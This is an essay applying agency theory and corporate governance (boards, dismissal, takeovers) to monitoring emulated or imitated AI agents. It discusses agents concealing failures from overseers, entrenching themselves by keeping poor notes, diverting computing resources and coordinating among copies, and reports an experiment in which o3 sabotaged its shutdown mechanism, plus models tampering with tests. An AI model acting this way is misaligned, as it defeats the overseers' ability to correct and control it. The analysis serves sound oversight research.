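# Corporate monitoring devices and the oversight of imitated human agents

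## What an imitated agent is and why it would need watching

Shareholders own most large companies, and salaried managers run them. Managers may want things that don't benefit shareholders, so companies monitor them through outside auditors, internal controls on who may spend what, shareholder votes, a board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive, and the possibility that another firm will buy the company and replace its management. An imitated agent is software that acts as a particular human would. An owner who gave such software a manager's job could monitor it in the same ways. The owner could also read everything the software took in and wrote, save its state, and restart it from that point under changed conditions, which no employer can do with an employee. Below, "principal" means the party for whom the work is done, whether shareholders or the operator of an AI system.

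### Emulation and learned imitation

Software can imitate a person in two ways. One is emulation, which copies the functional structure of a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes emulations as software models that reliably mimic a brain's behaviour, and leaves aside whether they would have mental states. His argument only requires that they could do almost any cognitive work that people do, and that their owners could copy them freely and run them faster than a brain.

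No human emulation exists. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the adult human brain at about 86 billion neurons, compared with roughly 140,000 in a fruit fly and 300 in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists can map every connection between the roundworm's neurons. Mapping a human brain this way is far beyond what is technically and economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*.

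A learned imitation copies a person's behaviour without modelling the brain. A developer collects what a particular manager wrote, said and decided, and trains a model to produce what she would have produced in the same situation. The model should be good in situations the record covers well, but little better than a guess where the record is sparse. For example, ten thousand emails about budgets contain almost no evidence of what she would do with a bank account that nobody checked. An emulation of her brain would preserve that disposition even if she had never had occasion to show it.

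Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are only partly imitations. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. This is a kind of imitation, but the model imitates millions of writers at once, and it imitates what they wrote more than what they did at work. Developers then change the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This second stage does not require the model to act as a human would. If tampering with a software test earns the same score as fixing the software, training can reinforce the tampering, even if no programmer in the text ever tried it.

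Most of the experimental evidence on monitoring AI comes from these hybrids. The evidence about how software works, such as what a log captures or what a restart reproduces, should apply fairly well to imitated agents, but the evidence about motives applies much less well.

### Agency costs and empire-building

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to decide. If both look to their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. Three costs follow, and the agency cost is their sum:

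agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

The principal pays the monitoring cost, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The agent pays the bonding cost, which buys guarantees that the agent will not take certain harmful actions, or will compensate the principal for them. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. Eliminating the residual loss usually costs more than it saves. A principal should accept 3 of waste if preventing it would mean spending another 5 on checks.

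Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, sort the complaints against managers into four kinds: low effort, perquisites (comfort and prestige at the investors' expense), excessive growth, and outright expropriation. Jensen and Meckling built their model on perquisites. A decade later Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, focused on excessive growth, or empire-building, in which a manager expands the organisation or their own control beyond what serves the principal. Growth puts more resources under a manager's control and tends to bring higher pay, because pay rises with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotion also need a steady supply of new posts. Jensen expected empire-building to be worst in firms with free cash flow, meaning cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs.

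Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, consumption then fell, and the companies were left with too much capacity and a lot of cash. They kept exploring even though average returns were below the cost of capital. Jensen cites estimates that what they found was worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses far from their own. Mobil acquired Marcor, a retailer, and Exxon acquired Vydec, which made office equipment.

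All this fits both empire-building and honest misjudgement about the price of oil, and Jensen himself puts some of the failed acquisitions down to bad luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for how share prices moved. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration spending, whereas industrial firms' shares tended to rise on news of more investment. Investors evidently thought that the oil managers were overspending, though we can't tell from share prices why the managers did it.

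Suppose a company emulates a successful and ambitious division head. The emulation would copy whatever in her brain made control attractive to her. Shulman notes that all copies of a saved emulation start with its motives and loyalties, though different experiences may later make them diverge. Part of Jensen's mechanism would no longer apply, since an emulation without a salary gains nothing from the link between pay and sales. But the emulation would still want control, and would probably come to want it over new things, such as processor time, access rights and further copies of itself. Selection would probably make this worse, because companies would pay to copy people who had risen to the top, and those people are presumably keener than most on running things.

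A learned imitation can seek resources because the person it imitates did. If the division head regularly argued for a bigger budget, a model that predicts her well will argue for one too, and the effect on the company's finances is the same whether or not the model has anything like ambition.

### The deterrence condition

Watching an agent does some good by itself, since a principal who sees a bad decision early can reverse it. Most corporate monitoring is also supposed to deter, and for that the arithmetic has to come out right. Let G be what the agent gains from misconduct, S the sanction if someone detects it, and p the probability of detection as the agent estimates it. An agent that weighs only averages will hold back when

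p × S > G

If misconduct gains an agent 10 and the sanction is 40, the probability of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent, to deter it. At 20 per cent the expected sanction is 8, so the agent still gains 2 on average. At 30 per cent it is 12, so the agent loses 2. This assumes that the agent keeps the gain even when caught. If the agent must return it, the threshold falls to 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent.

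A principal can raise p by watching more closely or raise S by punishing more severely, but the two are not fully interchangeable. If the gain is still 10 and the agent still keeps it when caught, a sanction of 8 puts the threshold at 125 per cent, so even perfect surveillance would not deter the agent.

The gain differs considerably between kinds of misconduct. Ma and Shleifer observe that a manager who wastes a dollar of the firm's money on needless investment may get only a few cents' worth of prestige, while one who diverts a dollar into his own pocket gets the whole dollar. Dollar for dollar, then, empire-building ought to be much easier to deter than theft. But successful empire-building also changes the other side of the inequality, because it lowers S for everything the manager does afterwards. In *Management entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny model a chief executive who becomes hard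 to replace by growing the firm in directions that suit his own talents. The larger the enterprise over which those talents are spread, the more profit the firm would lose under a successor, and the more latitude the incumbent can demand.

Pay is the main alternative to punishment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether an employee works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds; otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the employee shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 without any monitoring. But this depends on the employee wanting money. If an imitated agent has nothing to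 spend a bonus on, its overseer has to rely more on monitoring.

### Five assumptions of corporate monitoring

Corporate monitoring was designed for humans rather than software, and it depends on conditions that humans meet so reliably that people seldom state them. Five of these conditions matter here because each either makes detection more likely or gives the sanction more force.

1. The monitor keeps pace with the agent. An overseer and a manager live through the same number of working hours, so a monthly review covers a month of decisions. An agent's speed factor is the number of hours of human-equivalent work it goes through in one hour of clock time. Once that number is well above one, the monthly review covers years, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt is among those who doubt that conventional monitoring can cope.

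2. The records are out of the agent's reach. If a bookkeeper can rewrite the ledger, an inspection of the ledger finds only what the bookkeeper did not trouble to hide.

3. The monitor's interests are separate from the agent's. An auditor who shares in the proceeds has no reason to report them. When the monitor is a copy of the agent, the principal has to ask how separate the two can be.

4. Detection leads to a sanction that the agent minds. Dismissal costs a human executive income and standing. Deletion might seem far worse, but an agent that regards its surviving copies as itself may hardly care. The view is not eccentric: Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the idea that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

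5. Past or trial conduct predicts conduct on the job. Employers rely on references and probation for this reason, and Shulman proposes something similar for emulations, with staged tests of copies. The prediction fails if the agent behaves well only while it believes that someone is testing it.

### Whether agency theory applies to AI at all

All of this borrows from the economics of human agents, and researchers dispute how far that economics applies. The dispute began with a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He expected machine learning to make measurable goals, such as profit or few complaints, ever easier to pursue, until they crowded out what people actually wanted. He also expected that systems that happened to seek influence would spread, and that humans would eventually lose control.

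The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim about agency. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, distinguishes agency rents, the extra that agents earn because principals cannot see everything they know and do, from agency failure, where the principal gets less of what he wanted. He finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Christiano's scenario needs losses so large that people end up worse off than if they had never delegated, and Hanson knows of nothing in the research on agency to support that. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, as clever as an agent can be, yet the losses in those models are modest. A twelve-year-old monarch, in Hanson's example, is not obviously worse off with cleverer advisers. He concludes that those who think AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied should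 have to show why.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put Hanson's reading to Christiano, who rejected it. He argued that the rents may be of ordinary size but still make AI systems richer as a group, so that humans face a competitor, possibly a violent one, for influence over the future. The resulting loss to humans falls outside any agency model. Similarly, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, an economist would not count the employer's injury as an agency rent.

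Carlier and Davidson's second answer concerns what the models assume. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out the case where the agent finds a catastrophic option the principal never thought of. Few have a principal less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found two after a long search and conversations with several contract theorists. Results often depend on fine details of the set-up. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract and that the agent works for a wage. Carlier and Davidson think the wage assumption matters least, because computing power could replace the wage.

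Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, used Hanson's own example to argue the point about enforcement. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. Armstrong argues that agents in business betray their principals less thoroughly because institutions catch and punish them. One commenter replied that a list of deposed children proves little without knowing whether child rulers fell from power more often than adult ones. That seems right, and Armstrong doesn't give that comparison. His examples do show that the modest losses in economists' models depend on someone being able to impose S.

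Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument about what existing models can show, because a model is no evidence against a danger that its assumptions exclude. But Hanson's demand for a mechanism is still reasonable, since anyone who expects ruinous losses from a particular kind of agent should say which feature of the agent would cause them.

Experiments have since partly answered the question for language models by showing that their aims can diverge from a principal's. *Of Models and Tin-Men*, a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task, according to a comment one of the two left under Hanson's post. Rauba and colleagues argue from later experiments that systems of language-model agents combine private information with conflicting goals, the two ingredients of an agency problem.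 Much of their evidence on goals comes from simulations in which the model faced replacement, so it shows that such conflicts can arise but gives little indication of how common they are in ordinary work.

Imitated agents are an easier case for agency theory than the AI in Christiano's scenario. A faithful copy of a manager is about as clever as the manager and would misbehave mostly in human ways, which principals know something about. Carlier and Davidson themselves consider enforceable contracts plausible while AI systems are roughly as smart as people. Speed and copying complicate the comparison. An emulation that does a year of thinking between two board meetings is no wiser than its original, but its board is in much the same position as the weak principal whom economists have hardly modelled.

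Copying makes agents easier to replace but may also make it easier for them to coordinate. Hanson lists agents who are difficult to replace and agents who coordinate easily among the things that make agency harder. A copyable agent is simple to replace, and Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition between AI agents could keep rents down, since a principal could hold an auction and pick the candidate with the smallest incentive problem. But if all the candidates are fresh copies of one ambitious manager, they all have the same incentive problem and may find it easy to cooperate. The auction therefore helps only if the bidders are copied from different people.

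## Boards of directors and the power to dismiss

Shareholders in a large company are usually too numerous and too poorly informed to supervise its managers, so they elect a board of directors to do it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) explain the board's job by dividing a decision into four steps: proposing a use of resources (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved (monitoring). The same managers usually initiate and implement. Fama and Jensen argue that when those managers own little of the company, other people need to ratify and monitor. For example, a division head can propose a factory and build it, but she shouldn't also approve it or judge whether it was worth building.

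A company's board approves the largest proposals, judges the top managers' work, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Fama and Jensen expect it to ask senior managers about each other's work as well as their own, and to ask junior managers about the senior ones. They also expect that firing a senior manager who sits on the board will require the board's consent, since otherwise the chief executive could punish managers who spoke up. Their evidence is that very different organisations, including mutual insurers, universities and large law firms, have ended up with much the same division of labour. This suggests that the arrangement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but it doesn't show how much misconduct a board prevents.

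Outside directors, who have no other job at the company, often hold most of the board seats. Their fees may be small, and Fama and Jensen think they work mainly for their reputations, which suffer if the company fails badly. But a director can also protect their reputation by leaving before that happens. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that after directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse, were more likely to restate their earnings, and more often faced class actions for securities fraud. The departures themselves may do some damage, but we would expect this pattern if directors tend to quit when they see trouble coming.

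### Why chief executives withhold information

A board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers a board that both advises and monitors her. If she tells the board more, it gives her better advice but also monitors her more closely. She may tell an independent board less because it is a tougher monitor, so shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to her.

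*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) adds dismissal, pay and AI to this trade-off. The chief executive in its model is a human who consults an AI system, not an AI that does the executive's job. She finds a deal, has an even chance of assessing it correctly, and then checks whether she did. If she failed, she can take the deal to the board, which will probably assess it correctly. But asking for help reveals her failure, and a tough board will then replace her.

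Let w be her bonus for a successful deal, B the value to her of keeping the job, q the chance that the board gets the deal right, and π the chance that the board turns out to be tough. She asks for help only if

q × w + (1 − π) × B ≥ B

which simplifies to π ≤ q × w / B. If the board is any tougher than that, she keeps quiet.

Ferreira and Li illustrate this with numbers which, multiplied by a thousand, make the job worth 48 to the executive and the best bonus 40, with a board that gets 60 per cent of deals right. Asking the board for help adds 24 to her expected bonus, so she will accept a chance of dismissal of up to 24/48, or 50 per cent. If she also has an AI system that can solve a fifth of the deals she can't, asking the board instead of the AI improves her chance of the bonus by only 40 percentage points. The best bonus also falls, to about 33, because the firm can pay less for a safer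 job. She will therefore accept a chance of dismissal of only about 13.3/48, or 28 per cent. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which keeps more executives who ought to be dismissed. Having the AI as an alternative is enough to cause this damage, since she still takes her failed deals to the board, whose advice is better.

AI that makes the executive herself better at assessing deals also leads to a friendlier board, though in that case the company gains overall. If AI makes the directors better advisers, shareholders can choose a tougher board, but Ferreira and Li find that monitoring still weakens unless AI improves the board's advice substantially more than it improves the executive's alternative. AI that helps directors discover failed deals changes nothing in the model, because the contract already gives the executive enough reason to disclose them. It would matter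 if the board could prove that she had withheld information and penalise her under her contract. Ferreira and Li exclude this case because nobody can specify in advance the problems that a chief executive will face.

Shareholders can also encourage openness by giving the chief executive shares. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises another model, in which shares reduce her taste for empire-building, and shareholders who want her to talk to the board typically combine a generous grant with a friendly board. Critics usually see that combination as managers serving their own interests. Both explanations predict the combination, so its presence alone doesn't show which is right.

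### How often boards dismiss

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) describes a study of about 28,000 firm-years, each covering one company for one year. Boards forced out the chief executive over performance in 2.9 per cent of them. The low rate could mean that boards are lax, that most chief executives are competent, or that fear of dismissal keeps them in line.

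Researchers have therefore asked whether dismissals follow bad results. Weisbach (1988), in *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, found that poor performance was more strongly linked to the chief executive's resignation when outsiders dominated the board. Studies over the next two decades mostly found that performance had a modest effect on dismissals. A chief executive in the worst tenth of performers was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to lose the job in a given year than one in the best tenth.

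The study of 28,000 firm-years used a sharper test, a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. A company that returned 0.1 per cent to its shareholders is hardly better run than one that lost 0.1 per cent, so a board that judged management on its merits would treat the two alike. But chief executives whose companies had barely positive returns were roughly half as likely to lose their jobs as those whose companies had barely negative ones, a difference of about 1.9 percentage points. There was a similar difference between companies whose returns were just above and just below that of the S&P 500 index.

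Boards act on results, but they also act on differences that reveal almost nothing about the manager. This makes empire-building in particular harder to deter. A wasteful acquisition that cuts a return from 9 per cent to 6 per cent costs shareholders a great deal without taking the return below the threshold of zero.

### A board with the whole record

Ratification is the board function that is easiest to apply to an imitated agent. A human chief executive can sign a contract that the board never approved, and the company may then have to honour it. An owner could prevent an imitated agent from signing or paying until the board approves, provided that the software's access restrictions hold.

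The larger change is that the board can find out more. In Ferreira and Li's model, directors know only whether the executive came to them for help. Directors with an imitated agent's transcript would also see the deals it failed to assess and any other AI system it consulted, so the agent could no longer hide a failure by consulting another system. They could also prove that it had withheld something, at least if they had told it what to report. Shareholders accept a friendly board in exchange for information, which they shouldn't need to do if they already have the information. The model in *Biased Boards* favours a mildly antagonistic board when the chief executive has little information advantage.

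Monitoring an agent through its transcripts assumes that the directors understand them. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations delegate decisions because much of the relevant knowledge is "specific information", which is hard to pass from one person to another. A transcript is easy to pass on, but the directors still have to learn what it means. Suppose an agent serving as chief executive produces 20,000 pages a month, and each of five directors can read 30 pages an hour for 20 hours. Together they can read 3,000 pages, or 15 per cent. If they ask the agent which pages matter, they again depend on the chief executive for information. To choose well themselves, they need to know a good deal about the business.

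An agent that knows the board can read everything may avoid creating evidence of failure. In Ferreira and Li's model, checking an assessment is optional, and the executive learns she was wrong only if she checks. An imitated agent that feared dismissal could skip the check, leaving a complete transcript that shows no failure. The board would then have to require certain checks as well as read the results.

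The board may lose some of its other informants too. In Fama and Jensen's account, directors learn about the chief executive from ambitious colleagues and from subordinates. If one imitated agent does the work of a department, there may be no colleagues to ask, and copies of the agent would be unusual sources of information about it.

### Replacing an agent with its own saved state

Managers can protect themselves from dismissal by becoming hard to replace, as Shleifer and Vishny's chief executive does. Saving an agent's state undermines this strategy, because the board can then start a successor with the same talents within minutes. Only something the agent has acquired since the owner saved it could make it irreplaceable.

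An agent can still become irreplaceable through what it has learned since its last save. A successor started from a save made in March would not know that a supplier agreed in June to wait for payment, or why the agent abandoned a product in August. A human successor from outside the company would not know these things either, and would also have to learn the rest of the business. But a restored agent may be confidently out of date, because it remembers running the division and may not realise which of its memories are wrong. An agent that wanted to entrench itself would have a reason to keep poor notes, so that its knowledge existed only in its current state. The board can counter this by requiring written handover records and saving the agent more often.

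More frequent saves preserve more of the agent's knowledge, but also more of whatever went wrong. Suppose the board discovers in October that the agent has been diverting processor time to a private project, and the transcript shows that it formed the plan in June. The September save already contains the plan, so to remove it the board would have to restore the May save and lose everything useful the agent learned from June onwards. If the directors can't tell when the agent formed the plan, they may have to restore it to its original state.

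Much of the value of dismissing a manager comes from getting a different one, but even the agent's earliest save has the original person's motives. In Ferreira and Li's basic model, before anyone has AI, a chief executive who has failed on one deal has on average a one in three chance of solving the next one unaided, while a newcomer has a one in two chance. The whole benefit of replacing her comes from that difference. A fresh copy of her also has a one in three chance, so the company gains nothing by replacing her with it. Similarly, if the agent diverted processor time because the person it imitates would have done so given the chance, a restored copy with the same chance will probably do it again.

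Restoring an agent from an earlier save works well against faults it acquired on the job, such as a private plan, a corrupt bargain with a supplier or gradual drift in its behaviour. If the fault was there from the start, the board needs to change the agent's circumstances, for instance by removing its control over processor time, or install a copy of someone else.

Replacing a manager who has been copied many times could become very expensive. A company that fires one human manager has one vacancy. If it runs 400 copies of the same manager and one copy reveals a flaw in the original, the board has good reason to distrust all 400. Replacing them would mean filling 400 posts at once with copies of someone the company has never tried in those posts. Shleifer and Vishny's problem of managers who are too expensive to replace then applies to the lineage, meaning all the copies descended from one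 original, rather than to the individual manager. The company can easily replace one copy with another, but it may not be able to afford to give up the person they all imitate. An owner can limit this risk by employing copies of several people from the start, though it gives up some of the convenience of copying only the best one.

One clear advantage of dismissing an imitated agent rather than a human is that the board can undo the decision. If directors sometimes dismiss managers over a return of minus 0.1 per cent, some of those dismissals are mistakes, and a human manager may have taken another job by the time anyone notices. An owner who saves a copy of an imitated agent at the moment of dismissal can reinstate it with its knowledge intact.

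### Whether stopping one copy is a sanction

Dismissing a bad manager ends the harm she is doing in her post and gives managers a reason to behave. With humans, one act does both, so boards seldom need to distinguish the two effects. Stopping a copy of an imitated agent ends the harm that copy was doing, however it feels about being stopped, but it deters misconduct only if the agent, or other copies that hear of it, would rather avoid being stopped.

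Cheap replacement should make boards more willing to dismiss managers, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter misconduct. If misconduct gains a manager 10 and leads to dismissal one time in twenty, she must stand to lose more than 200 from dismissal to be deterred. If a board with a successor ready would dismiss her nine times in ten, a loss of just over 11 is enough. But dismissal deters an agent only if the agent loses something by it, and one with other copies still running may lose nothing.

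Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs*, a study of how the law could hold AI agents responsible, that an agent's goals determine how much it loses when a board stops it. If all copies of an agent want the same outcome and none cares which of them brings it about, a copy loses little by being stopped, since the others will carry on. Other goals are indexical, meaning that an agent counts them as achieved only if it achieves them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An agent with indexical goals loses everything it was working for when the board stops it, however many copies survive.

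Most human goals are indexical, according to Arbel and colleagues, and ambition seems a particularly clear case. A division head who wants to run the company wants to run it herself. If an emulation of her inherits that wish, it may well see another copy in the top job as a successful rival. A copy would also lose more by being stopped the longer it had run, from an hour of memories after its first hour to five years of work and relationships that no other copy shares after its fifth year.

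An emulation may also mind being stopped less than its original would. People who believe that they survive in their copies are probably more willing to become emulations, so the available emulations would disproportionately hold that belief. An agent that has seen its owner stop and restart copies every day may also come to regard it as routine. There is little evidence about how a learned imitation would react. The emails of the manager it imitates may show how she reacted to a threat of dismissal, but she never wrote about being one of 400 copies.

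Experiments on language models offer some evidence, though these models are only partly imitations of people. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". When they told models that this was the only copy and that it would never run again, resistance increased in every model that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That may be right, but the warning also said that the shutdown was permanent, and a model aiming only to finish its task might have resisted harder for that reason.

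A board that doesn't know which kind of goal its agent has can easily punish the wrong thing. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misconduct won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. In the second case, a board would have to stop every copy that shares the wrongdoer's goals. This would also work in the first case, because the wrongdoer would be among the copies stopped, but the company would lose the work of many copies that had done nothing wrong.

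A board might do better to take away something the agent needs regardless of how it views its copies. Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of corporation that humans own and AI agents run, with its own money and computing power. Almost any long-term goal requires such resources, so the threat of losing them should influence agents that are indifferent to being stopped. This sanction suits an empire-builder, which wants control over resources. But the owner must give the agent resources before it can confiscate them, and an agent with its own computing power is harder to supervise.

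Under Ferreira and Li's condition for asking for help, making dismissal more painful also leads an executive to tell less to a board that might dismiss her, because she values keeping her job more. In their model, shareholders could often solve this with severance pay, since an executive who leaves with enough money has less reason to hide things from a fully independent board. The model produces friendly boards only because it assumes a cap on severance.

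An owner could offer an imitated agent something similar by promising to keep its saved state after dismissal. The AI company Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its language models (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because models sometimes act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise reassures an agent only if the owner preserves what the agent cares about. An agent that values its last five years of experience may take no comfort from a copy made on its first day. An agent that is reassured has less reason to hide its failures, but also less reason to fear dismissal for misconduct. To encourage honest reporting while keeping dismissal a deterrent, the board could preserve agents that report their own failures and delete those caught concealing them, provided it can tell the two apart.

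## Shareholder votes and takeovers

Shareholders who think a board has been too easy on its managers can sell their shares, or they can stay and press for change, for example by voting against a director or campaigning for a different strategy. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman called these two kinds of response exit and voice.

A small shareholder who tries to improve how a company is run pays the full cost, while other shareholders get most of the benefit. Suppose an investor owns one ten-thousandth of a company and spends $1,000 studying its accounts and campaigning against a director. If this raises the company's value by $1 million, her share of the gain is $100, so she loses $900. Other small shareholders face similar arithmetic, so few of them monitor managers.

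Shareholders can easily sell their shares, but doing so puts little pressure on the company. Friedman (2009) points out that a shareholder can sell only to someone who takes her place, as if a customer had to find a replacement before he could stop using a shop. The company loses nothing from the sale unless it wants to raise money by issuing new shares. The seller still bears the cost of bad management, because buyers pay less for shares in a badly run company.

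### How takeovers discipline managers

A low share price threatens managers when it attracts a buyer who wants control. The legal scholar Henry Manne described this process in 1965, and *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999) reviews his argument. Poor management lowers expected profits, so the share price falls below what it would be under better managers. An outsider who expects to do better buys enough shares to control the board and replaces the managers. If profits improve, the share price rises and the outsider gains on the shares they bought. Manne called this the market for corporate control and thought it probably helped small shareholders most, because it protects them even if they do nothing.

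The process works only if bidders respond to low prices. This is hard to measure because prices rise when investors expect a bid, so a badly run company may not look cheap just before someone buys it. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011) avoided this problem by studying price falls that occurred when mutual funds had to sell shares because their own investors were withdrawing money. Such sales have little to do with how well a company is run. A fall in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6 per cent. Bidders therefore do respond to low prices, but a manager can also lose her job because investors withdrew money from a mutual fund that held her company's shares.

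### The free-rider problem

A bidder who would run a company better may still be unable to buy it. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that shareholders have a reason to hold out for a price that includes the full value of the improvement.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares trading at $10, each of which would be worth $15 under better managers. A bidder offers $12 a share, on condition that she gets a majority. Sellers would gain $2 a share and she would gain $3. But if enough others sell, an investor with a single share does better by keeping it, because it will be worth $15. If too few sell, the bid fails and he has a $10 share either way. He therefore keeps his share. When all the shareholders reason like this, the bid fails and their shares stay at $10.

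The bidder could offer $15, but then she gains nothing on the shares and loses whatever she pays her lawyers and bankers, say $400. She could try to buy some shares quietly at $10 first. She would gain $250 on 50 of them, which is less than her costs, and $500 on 100.

Grossman and Hart considered changing the company's charter so that shareholders who refuse to sell don't get the full benefit. For example, the charter might let a successful bidder take $2 a share from them. An unsold share is then worth only $13 to its owner, so an offer slightly above $13 should succeed, and the bidder makes nearly $2,000 before costs.

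*Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* explains that uncertainty also weakens the problem. Suppose the bidder promises to pay $12 whether or not she wins control, and a shareholder thinks she will succeed with probability q. Keeping the share is worth 10 + 5q dollars on average. If q is below 40 per cent, this is less than $12, so the shareholder should sell.

Bidders pay heavily for takeovers. *Enable Raiders*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, quotes average gains to the target's shareholders of 40 to 50 per cent over the previous share price. A bidder who expects to pay that much has no reason to bid for a company whose managers waste a tenth of its value, unless the merger brings other benefits. The threat of takeover therefore mainly deters serious mismanagement.

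### What managers did when states protected them

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed business combination laws. The laws stopped a hostile buyer from merging with the target or selling its assets for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Many buyers planned to repay their loans by selling the target's assets, so the delay made takeovers hard to finance.

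Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and one by a Californian company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The data cover 1976 to 1995 and contain about 224,000 observations, each of one factory in one year.

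| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1 per cent |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4 per cent |
| Yearly chance of closing or selling a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from 9 per cent |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to the company | Down 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 6.5 per cent |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Down just over 1 percentile |
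| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points |
| Company size and capital spending | No clear change |

Protected companies did not grow, though they should have if managers were mostly empire-builders. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers a quiet life and avoids both the unpleasant task of closing old plants and the effort of opening new ones. The only sign of empire-building was in head offices and other support offices, where staff grew by roughly a tenth, though that estimate is imprecise. They suggest that research on acquisitions finds more empire-builders because it looks at managers who buy companies. An agent that imitates an unusually ambitious manager may also be an empire-builder, but the owner of an agent that imitates a typical manager should watch for decisions it keeps putting off.

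*Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) challenges the use of these laws as natural experiments. Earlier state laws had protected most of the same companies until a Supreme Court decision ended that protection in 1982, so a comparison that starts in 1976 counts several years of strong protection as unprotected. Many companies also had their own defences or were covered by other laws. Massachusetts, for instance, had passed a different antitakeover law two years before its business combination law. Some companies had also lobbied for protection, and Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves report that Greyhound's executives practically wrote the Arizona statute.

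In a 2015 draft of the paper, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry retested seven outcomes from earlier research, including return on assets and capital spending. Once they allowed for these complications, business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. For five outcomes, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws. The laws had no significant effect on any of the outcomes among companies with their own defences.

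Bertrand and Mullainathan had already answered part of this objection. Their results for wages, plants and productivity held when they used only the years from 1987, well after the earlier laws had lost their force. That doesn't address the effects of other laws and companies' own defences, so the quiet-life result is weaker than it first appeared, though Karpoff and Wittry haven't overturned it.

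The antitakeover laws may have had very little effect. A poison pill is a defence that lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's stake passes a set level, which dilutes the bidder. A board can usually adopt one at short notice, so even a company without a pill has what lawyers call a shadow pill. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* uses this to explain why there is "scant evidence" that the laws consistently affected companies. If this is right, we can't use the laws to learn how managers would behave without a serious threat of takeover, because the laws never removed that threat.

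Hostile takeovers have become rare. Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2014) found in *Do Takeover Laws Matter* that hostile deals made up 40 per cent of completed takeovers of US listed companies in 1967, but less than 5 per cent on average after the late 1980s. From 1995 to 2013, a company's chance of a successful hostile takeover in any year was at most about 0.1 per cent. At that probability, the threat would deter a manager only if she stood to lose at least a thousand times what she gained from misconduct. The risk is presumably higher for badly run companies, and some managers agree to a friendly merger because they fear a hostile takeover. Even so, the threat of takeover looks like a weak deterrent for most managers today.

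### Activist funds

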